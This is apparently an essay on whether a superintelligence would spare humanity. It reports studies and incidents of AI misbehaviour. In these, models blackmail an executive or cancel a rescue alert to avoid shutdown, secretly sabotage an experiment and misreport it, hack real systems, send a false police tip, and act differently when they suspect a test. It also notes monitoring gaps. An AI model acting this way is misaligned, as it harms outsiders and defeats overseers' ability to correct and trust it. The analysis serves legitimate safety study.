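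People do sometimes change their deepest goals, though. One of Dung's explanations is that our final goals are really biological drives, such as the need for food and air, which nobody argues themselves out of. Even hunger strikers still feel hungry, but they put another goal ahead of eating. A system with many goals might revise some of them in light of others, as we do, but a system with a single goal would have no other goal to put ahead of it. So the defence works best for a mind like the paperclip maker, and a real superintelligence might not be that simple.

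Another philosopher, Peter Railton, suspects that intelligence and morality develop together. Psychopaths have some cognitive deficits, which suggests to him that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a superintelligence would usually acquire a moral sense in training, and removing it would damage its other abilities. Dung answers that such a system might be excellent at moral reasoning and still not care. This doesn't fully answer Railton, because responding to moral considerations involves more than describing them. Still, the deficits of psychopaths are weak evidence about machines.

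Dung also draws on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Programmers can attach the reward to almost anything, and the program can still become very good at earning it. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles forever instead of playing properly, and their skill never led them to evaluate whether circling was worthwhile.

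Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills under any reward at all, and whether his conclusion applies to other kinds of training. The second question matters because language models learn most of what they know by predicting human text, before any training with rewards.

### Does education improve goals?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, accepts that a superintelligence could in principle care only about paperclips. But he rejects the orthogonality thesis as a practical guide and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead, in which the angle between intelligence and good goals is large but less than 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, becoming more intelligent would bring a mind no closer to good goals, but at 80 degrees, each step towards intelligence would also take it 17 percent as far towards good goals.

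His evidence comes from people. He argues that education has widened our sympathies and helped to end slavery and emancipate women. He also treats the Second World War as a test on the scale of a civilisation. With a few exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg, he says, the scholars who supported the Nazis were second-rate, while the Allies attracted thinkers who built better weapons and broke the enemy's codes.

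The Second World War is a poor test of whether intelligence makes people kinder. Germany had driven out its Jewish scientists, who could hardly have worked for the Nazis whatever their views, and one of the main victors was Stalin's Soviet Union. The history of education is better evidence, but education works on people who already have some sympathy for others. It may strengthen that sympathy but be unable to create it. Aaronson has since become more worried. In a 2025 post on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he still didn't know whether goals and abilities are independent in practice, but he had concluded that governments should be more cautious about AI.

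In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might lead to kindness. A system might see some advantage in being kind, it might keep a kind disposition it already had, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare for it.

### A moral machine might not take our side

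Dung says in a footnote that a superintelligence that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might cause our extinction, if that were morally good. He adds that we probably ought not to resist in that case.

Few moral theories recommend exterminating humanity, but some come close. A machine that tried to create as much happiness as possible might replace us with digital minds that were happier and used less energy. A machine that counted a chicken's pain as equal to the same pain in a person might see us mainly as the cause of factory farming. It could close the farms without killing anyone, and a machine that believed people have rights would have to find a solution like that. But moral realists can't promise that the true morality protects us, because they think it doesn't depend on what we would like.

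A moral machine might keep us alive but not leave us free. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold want machines to be ethically superhuman for safety, but they ask whether such machines would police our values. Mindplex's *Superintelligence and ethics* (2024) introduces the problem with an anthropologist who spends years among a remote tribe. Someone in her position could come to admire the tribe and still find some of its customs cruel. If she also had absolute power over the tribe, its members would have to hope she was tolerant as well as good.

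### Values learned from human writing

AI systems might also learn kindness from us. A language model learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, most of it by people who love their children and think murder is wrong. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, a contest essay, interprets Aaronson's argument as being about such systems and asks whether one would sacrifice countless cute cats for a negligible gain in its goal. Anyone who expects it to hold back, even though nobody told it to protect cats, already doubts the orthogonality thesis in practice.

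However, a mind can learn about human concerns without sharing them. The essay compares the problem to *King Lear*, in which two of the king's daughters know what he wants to hear and say it, then turn on him once they have his kingdom.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, makes a similar distinction. In a September 2026 interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagined telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really intelligent one would realise that we wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live in a better world. Greater intelligence would therefore protect us from such misunderstandings. But Hinton added that present systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal we give them, rather than to protect our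 well-being.

Human writing also contains a good deal of cruelty. A paperclip maker has no interest in torturing anyone, the contest essay points out, but a more human mind might. It asks readers to compare a random mind, with a 99 percent chance of killing everyone and a 1 percent chance of supporting human prosperity, with a mind trained on human writing that has a 90 percent chance of supporting our survival, a 9 percent chance of killing us and a 1 percent chance of making us suffer. The essay is unsure which to prefer. Let extinction count as 0, a good future as 1 and the future of suffering as −S. The random mind is then worth 0.01 and the human-like mind is worth

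0.90 − 0.01 × S

The human-like mind is the better choice unless S is greater than 89, meaning the suffering would be more than 89 times as bad as the good future would be good. Some people think endless torture would be that bad. The percentages are invented, but they show how a small chance of something worse than death could outweigh a large increase in our chance of survival.

### A near miss that lasts

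Sceptics doubt that training would transfer human values accurately enough. The contest essay imagines developers who reward an AI for making people happy. Because happiness and smiling go together in training, the AI ends up wanting smiles. It later works out that its makers meant happiness, but it doesn't want to change its goal, because it would then produce fewer smiles. It hides its real goal until it has power and then forces everyone to smile forever.

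In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good outcomes are a very narrow target. They compare hoping for one to predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A novelist could invent hundreds of routes to that result, but it won't happen unless something powerful aims for it.

Nobody is aiming at eight purple whales, though, while thousands of people are trying to make AI systems that treat humans well. The comparison holds only if those efforts have almost no influence on what a superintelligence would end up wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this, but they need their argument about training to show it.

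### Would it want to rule?

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks these fears confuse intelligence with ambition. He wrote to the essay's author that few of the best scientists and engineers want to become leaders, and that AI assistants won't want to take over "unless we build that drive into them". In other posts, which Futurism quotes, he attributed people's drives for dominance and submission to our evolution as a social species. He also observed that politicians and executives happily lead staff cleverer than they are. He hadn't softened when Forlini (2026) interviewed him that October for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

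He is surely right that intelligence doesn't bring a love of power with it. But the chess robot in Omohundro's example had none either, and gathered money and computers only because they would help it win. A scientist with no wish to lead may still fight hard for a laboratory. The comparison with clever staff also leaves out important differences, since employees share their bosses' human feelings, live under the same laws and usually can't run the country without their bosses.

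Hinton thinks that any capable AI agent will develop sub-goals of staying alive and gaining more control. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. He said the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He also thought that keeping machines permanently subservient wouldn't work (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*).

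LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He wants engineers to hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within built-in limits. The most important would be empathy and submission to humans, alongside many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

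Hinton's and LeCun's proposals are less alike than LeCun suggests. A submissive machine would do what we tell it, while Hinton's would overrule us whenever it thought our safety required it, as a good mother takes a battery out of her baby's mouth however loudly the baby screams. If Hinton's approach worked, people would live like well-loved children who never grow up, which is much better than extinction but may still be a form of disempowerment.

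One advantage of maternal care is that it might be self-preserving. Hinton expects that most AI "mothers" wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. A mother would refuse a pill that ended her love for her child, for the same reason that the AI in the contest essay refuses to stop wanting smiles. So agents' tendency to preserve their goals is dangerous if the goals are bad but helpful if they are good. Hinton isn't certain that this would be enough. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that in October 2026 he was still asking whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive in a system able to rewrite its own code.

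The harder problem is creating the right instinct in the first place. Parental instincts in animals often respond to crude signals. A cuckoo chick kills a reed warbler's young by pushing them out of the nest. The warbler then wears itself out feeding the chick, which grows to several times the warbler's size, because the chick's wide mouth and rapid calls trigger the urge to feed. A machine with an urge to protect things that seem helpless and human might likewise find something that satisfies the urge better than we do.

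### What a friendly superintelligence might do for us

The people building these systems expect enormous benefits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thought this might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. Altman wrote the same year that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. In 2025 he predicted that intelligence and energy would be "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

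Some of the science has already begun. As Ma reports, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude model had helped discover an enzyme system with properties similar to those of CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

The hopes for wealth follow from faster research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If average income grows by 2 percent a year, it rises about sevenfold in a century. To rise that much in ten years, it would have to grow by about 22 percent a year, more than twice as fast as China's economy grew in its best decades. Rendall and colleagues add that such growth might remove scarcity as a cause of war, and that AI could help countries check that others were keeping arms agreements.

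They also report sceptics' objection that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. A new drug still has to be tested in people, and side effects take time to appear. Some problems also persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. An effective measles vaccine has existed since the 1960s, yet the disease still kills around 100,000 people a year, mostly young children whom vaccination programmes never reached. A superintelligence might run those programmes well, but governments would have to let it, or it would have to overrule them.

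Supporters give several reasons to expect a friendly system. Customers want assistants that help them, so companies have a strong motive to make AI behave well. If progress is gradual, developers can correct each system's faults before they build the next. And a very intelligent system should understand what people mean, so it shouldn't cause a disaster by misinterpreting instructions. These are good reasons to expect useful products in the near future, but they are weaker for a superintelligence, because customers couldn't reject a system that had taken over, and a system can understand what people want without caring about it.

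In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggested solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The promised benefits therefore depend on solving the problem that worries the pessimists, and they are no evidence that anyone will solve it. They do explain why people who fear superintelligence may still want it. Hinton told his audience in October 2026 that AI's potential benefits were too great to abandon the technology. Anyone who wants to delay it must also consider the people whom an earlier cure would have saved.

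### Would worthier successors make up for our loss?

A few people would accept the end of humanity if something better replaced us. Yudkowsky and Soares quote two of them in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all. He reasoned that we succeeded earlier species and that it is arrogant to think our form should last forever. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against future digital life.

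Others hold a gentler version of this view. Daniel Faggella interviews people about what would make an AI a "worthy successor", including Aaronson in *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) describes future AIs as grandchildren who will do wonderful things among the stars. The reviewer doesn't want people to die suddenly, and expects a superintelligence to have a wider range of values than ours, with room for compassion.

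Someone can be content for other minds to inherit the universe without being content for them to kill us. Parents usually hope that their children will outlive them, but not that their children will murder them. And just as past conquests don't justify another invasion, our ancestors' displacement of other species doesn't make it right for a superintelligence to exterminate us.

Yudkowsky and Soares share more of the successor view than their opponents tend to assume. They care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on computer chips and have values unlike ours, and they want humanity to build superintelligence someday. But they don't expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to be a worthy successor. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds and might prevent any from arising. In a parable by Soares,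 an engineer is comforted by the thought that an AI's values will be complex. The AI kills everyone, including the children of alien civilisations, and fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows in which no two puppets ever say the same thing, with nobody left to watch.

The parable is a good answer to anyone who thinks complexity or intelligence is enough to make a successor worthy, but a weaker one to the Mindplex reviewer, who also expects compassion. The disagreement with the reviewer is about what training produces, and the reviewer offers little evidence beyond the hope that wider values would include kinder ones.

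Someone who mainly wants the universe to be full of worthy minds also has little reason to hurry. A century's delay would put only about one part in 55 million of the reachable universe out of range. If waiting a century raised the chance of a worthy successor by even 1 percent of its present value, the gain would be more than half a million times the loss. Hurrying would make sense only if people were likely to destroy themselves, or lose the ability to build such minds, while they waited.

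## How do today's AI systems treat people when goals conflict?

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, only the AI systems that companies train now. Many of these are language models that work as agents, meaning they send emails, edit files and run programs as well as write text. Researchers have put such agents in invented situations where harming somebody would help the agent reach a goal. Agents have also harmed real outsiders in tests that went wrong.

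### Blackmail and the server room

*Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, carried out with Anthropic, tested 16 models. In its best-known scenario, the model handles email for an invented company and has a harmless goal, such as making American industry more competitive. It reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair, and that he will shut it down that afternoon and replace it with another system. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model misbehaved.

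In another scenario, models could leak secret documents to a competitor that shared their goal. According to Kraus, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them 4 percent of the time and GPT-4o 6 percent, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the Gemini models did so 99 or 100 percent of the time. Anthropic released Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 about four months apart, so this behaviour seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

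The most extreme scenario comes closest to testing whether an AI would spare people. Kyle is stuck in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him. An automatic alert has gone to the emergency services, but the model can cancel it. Most of the models canceled the alert in at least some runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. Kraus concludes that current models have virtually no firm limits when their survival or their goal is at stake. The programmer Simon Willison calls the scenario "particularly contrived".

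The blackmail scenario is contrived. The researchers deliberately closed off gentler ways for the model to achieve its goal, and a system trained to continue text might do whatever the plot seems to require. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, compares research of this kind to the 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes using language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human motives into the animals. The blackmail study is less open to the complaint about anecdotes because it has counts and a control condition, but the complaint about motives is harder to answer.

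Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in under 7 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. This result counts against the idea that the models were just playing along with an obvious test, though what a model writes about its situation isn't always a reliable guide to what causes its behaviour.

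### New models and new scenarios

Anthropic's newer models no longer blackmail anyone in tests of this kind. The company believes earlier models picked up the behaviour from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It is good news if further training removed the behaviour, but the scenario is now famous, so the models might also have learned to recognise the test.

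Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore tried new scenarios. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment because the experiment would stop a model from reporting that it withdraws its consent. The project leader has overruled the agent, which can still edit the code. The researchers ran twelve models through this scenario 20 times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, hid an action once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, but each openly blocked or changed the experiment in some runs, ranging from 2 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

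These rates are rough. If a model never does something in 20 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 16 percent by the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues use. They also searched for failures and adjusted the scenario mostly by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might fail in versions that nobody has tried.

In a second scenario, the founder of a failed company has quietly paid himself $35,000 and asks an agent to help him close the books. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a file, but refused to forge board minutes. In another run, it sent the misleading figure, then realized what was happening and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude kept raising a safety problem after a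 fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive had dismissed it, and coached an employee on how to blow the whistle.

Much of this disobedience seems aimed at protecting investors, the public or another AI system, which is very different from indifference to people. But it also makes such systems harder to control, because an agent that overrides its operators whenever it thinks somebody needs protection is only as safe as its judgement. Hinton's machine mother would have the same fault. LeCun's submissive machine would have the opposite one, since it might have kept helping the founder throughout.

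### Putting a price on lives

Another way to study how models treat people is to ask them to choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave models many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving several people from a fatal illness, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers, and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

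P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fitted larger models better, which suggests that their preferences form a more coherent whole. Some of those preferences were ugly. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The ten-to-one figure sounds more precise than it is. To get it, the researchers assumed that the utility of saving N lives rises with the logarithm of N:

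U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

On such a curve, going from one life to ten adds only 2.3 × a, as does going from a thousand to ten thousand. A modest difference in how the model rates two nationalities can therefore produce a large exchange rate between their lives. The questions also forced the model to pick one side. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell let GPT-4o treat the lives as equal in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), it mostly did. But the blogger Arctotherium repeated the forced choices on newer models in October 2025 and again found large inequalities by race and nationality in most of them. Grok 4 Fast came close to treating everyone alike.

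So the forced choices probably reflect biases that the models absorbed in training, not a settled plan to sacrifice Americans. We also can't infer from them what a model would do if it had real power over the people in the question, because answers to hypothetical dilemmas may not predict behavior.

### From bad code to hostile remarks

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

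A control experiment suggests why. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the hostile remarks disappeared, although the code was the same. The model seems to have learned what sort of character would secretly sabotage a user's program, and then behaved like that character in other situations too. OpenAI researchers later found patterns inside such models that are also active when a model reads villains' words. The researchers could largely undo the damage by training the models on a few hundred good examples.

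People chose the bad examples in that experiment, but a November 2025 Anthropic paper, described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, showed that the effect can also start from cheating in ordinary coding exercises. The researchers taught a model ways to cheat, then trained it on real exercises that Anthropic had used in developing Claude. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools. Telling it in advance that cheating was acceptable in these exercises removed at least three-quarters of this wider misbehaviour, presumably because cheating no longer implied a bad character.

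In the usual argument for extinction, a superintelligence is indifferent to people and wants the atoms they are made of. These models behaved more like villains in human fiction. That is a different danger and perhaps a more treatable one, since a small amount of training could turn the character on or off. But a friendly character may be easy to undo for the same reason, and nobody knows how well it would last through the much longer training that a superintelligence would need.

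### When the victims were real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice target. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet.

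The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. It put malicious software in a public library that programmers use, and after outside computers installed it, the model got into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that everything around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic then re-ran the model from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier events were much more likely to recognise a real system.

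The other models behaved somewhat better. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped as soon as it recognised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because it carried on in most re-runs. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked on the assumption that it had permission. It attacked far less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission.

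Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and that they had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, cooperate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. It has studied three of the four cases in depth, but its view of the fourth is still preliminary. Anthropic also searched 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

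These incidents bear more directly on our survival than the blackmail does. The models were trying to finish an exercise, not defend themselves or take revenge, and other people's property was useful for finishing it. This is roughly what Yudkowsky's argument about "going hard" predicts. However, Mythos 5 stopped once it could no longer doubt that its victims were real, which a completely indifferent system would have had no reason to do. Concern for the victims would explain this, but a learned rule against unauthorised attacks would explain it equally well.

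Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, from tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The technology writer Moody (2026) reports that agents in these tests invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. So the lack of concealment from Anthropic in the first four cases doesn't show how models treat outsiders in general.

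Moody dislikes the word "rogue" for such agents because it makes software sound like a rebellious person and obscures more important questions. That is a fair complaint about the headlines, since the systems were mostly doing too much of what people had asked, which is a different problem from rebellion. But the difference may not matter much to the people affected.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder. Models worked around restrictions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal. The most unsettling case was a small one from July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page invited information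 about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The model posed as someone who might know about a case and sent the police a false tip, The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports. A person with the same pointless task would probably have thought of the victim's family and chosen another page. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

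### Evidence of restraint

Incidents like these are rare compared with how much people use the models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest of Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, reports that automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 1 in 500,000. It found no long-term strategic deception. On one test of reckless behaviour, the failure rate fell from 25 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. In a harder test, where the testers wrote the beginning of the model's turn, Mythos Preview still did something destructive 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

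Models also often refuse when someone openly asks for help hurting people. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to about 99.8 percent of such requests in conversation. Models have a worse record when they operate a computer. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes in that setting, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. A model that has learned to refuse a harmful question may not recognise the same harm in a task such as filling in a spreadsheet.

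Anthropic also trains its models on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. These include not secretly sabotaging work and behaving the same whether or not anyone is watching. The five Claude models in the sabotage scenario hid nothing in 100 runs, but neither did models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, so it is hard to credit the constitution. The cybersecurity investigation provides more direct evidence. In it, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training made models less prone to the biased reasoning of Mythos 5.

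Newer models seem better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, while its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 percent of the time. The successors did harm only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30 percent rate may therefore overstate the danger, but it is still surprisingly high for models whose makers already knew about the problem.

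### Is the risk low because the models are good?

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably can't do much serious harm without anyone noticing, that they are very unlikely to be hiding severe misalignment that affects everything they do, and that monitoring would probably stop most of the remaining harm.

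METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's case far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

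The monitoring has known gaps. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack. Because METR's judgement rests on models' limited abilities, the present reassurance will weaken as models improve, even if their behaviour stays as good as it is now.

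### Why good behaviour in a weak system proves little

A system may behave well only because it is still too weak to gain by behaving badly, like Bostrom's calculator of pi. So we need to ask how likely a system would be to behave well even if it didn't care about us.

Suppose we think 90 percent of new models care about people, 5 percent are careless about them, and 5 percent don't care but strategically behave well while they are weak. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that a set of tests catches most of the careless models but few of the strategic ones.

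| Kind of system | Before testing | Chance of passing | After passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about people | 90% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Careless about people | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Doesn't care, but behaves well while weak | 5% | 90% | 4.7% |

Passing one of these tests nearly rules out carelessness, but it is almost no evidence against the more dangerous possibility that the system is pretending. More tests of the same sort won't help much, because a system that can pass one by pretending can probably pass the next the same way.

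Present systems are probably poor at pretending, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro confessed as soon as somebody asked the right question. If a strategic system had only a 20 percent chance of passing a test, a pass would cut the probability that the tested system is strategic from 5 percent to about 1 percent. Good behaviour in a weak system can therefore be decent evidence about its motives. But this evidence gets weaker as systems get better at recognising tests, and it is weakest for a superintelligence. Upstox reports that Claude Opus 4.6 already became more compliant when it suspected a test, although Anthropic called the effect moderate and didn't think it had hidden important problems.

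Even an accurate reading of today's models' motives might not apply to later models, which will be trained differently and have options that no earlier model had. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether more powerful systems would try to seize control, and that good scores may only mean that training taught the models to game the benchmarks. Looking inside the models might eventually help, because it doesn't rely on how they choose to behave. In the Mythos 5 case, it gave only weak hints that the model was less sure of the simulation than it claimed.

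Misbehaviour in staged tests is hard to interpret for related reasons. Researchers try many scenarios and publish the ones that produce something alarming, and models may treat an implausible story as fiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its sabotage most often and also wrote most often that it might be in a test. Yet it hid its sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote this and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, so suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain the behaviour. An alarming run proves that a model can act that way, but we can't infer from it how often a model would do so outside the laboratory, let alone what a far more capable one would do.

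The models may have thought these scenarios were fictional, but that alone is no reason to dismiss them. Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation, but the computers it broke into were real.

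## Is it true that competition makes a pause impossible?

Many people building AI say they fear it, and they usually cite competition as their reason for continuing. They argue that if one company or country stops, another will build superintelligence anyway, so stopping only gives up the lead. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given this kind of reason for taking part.

If competition does make a pause impossible, we will find out whether a superintelligence would spare us, but that impossibility isn't evidence either way. It is probably true that no company or country could prevent superintelligence by stopping alone. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, think an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It is much less clear that the competitors couldn't all stop together, because that depends partly on how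 dangerous they think winning would be.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two equally capable countries, A and B, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or stop. For each country, being the only one to have it is worth 10, a world where nobody builds it is worth 6, and losing the race is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. The numbers are invented, and each pair of payoffs lists A's first.

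| | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| A stops | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between people and AI systems. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, although both would prefer 6.

Now suppose both countries believe the winner's system has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and both value extinction at −30. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

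| | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A races | −2, −2 | 2, −6 |
| A stops | −6, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B stops, A now does better by stopping too, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will stop if it is sure enough that the other will. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the perceived risk of extinction passes 10 percent.

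The countries could still race, because each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. In this example, A should stop only if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop. A reliable way to check on B could therefore change A's decision, even if nothing else changed.

A pause also requires both countries to be afraid. If B thought the risk was only 2 percent, it would expect 9.2 from racing alone and would race whatever A did. A would then race too, however frightened it was.

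Hatred of losing also makes an agreement harder. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. If both countries in the example thought losing was as bad as extinction, each would need to be 80 percent sure that the other would stop, instead of 50 percent.

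Joining the race adds danger, because a close rival leaves everyone less time for safety work. People who say that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway tend to assume that their own participation adds none. If A's entry raised the risk of extinction from 20 percent to more than about 31 percent, A would do better to stay out even if B carried on.

### More rivals, and better-informed ones

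*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its progress is its skill minus its care. The team with the most progress wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about their own skill and each other's.

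A simple case shows why. In it, teams care only about winning safely themselves, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Solving the model for *n* teams gives an average level of care of 1/*n* if teams know nobody's skill, and 1/(*n* + 1) if they know everybody's. The chance of disaster is then as follows.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know everybody's skill |
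|---|---|---|
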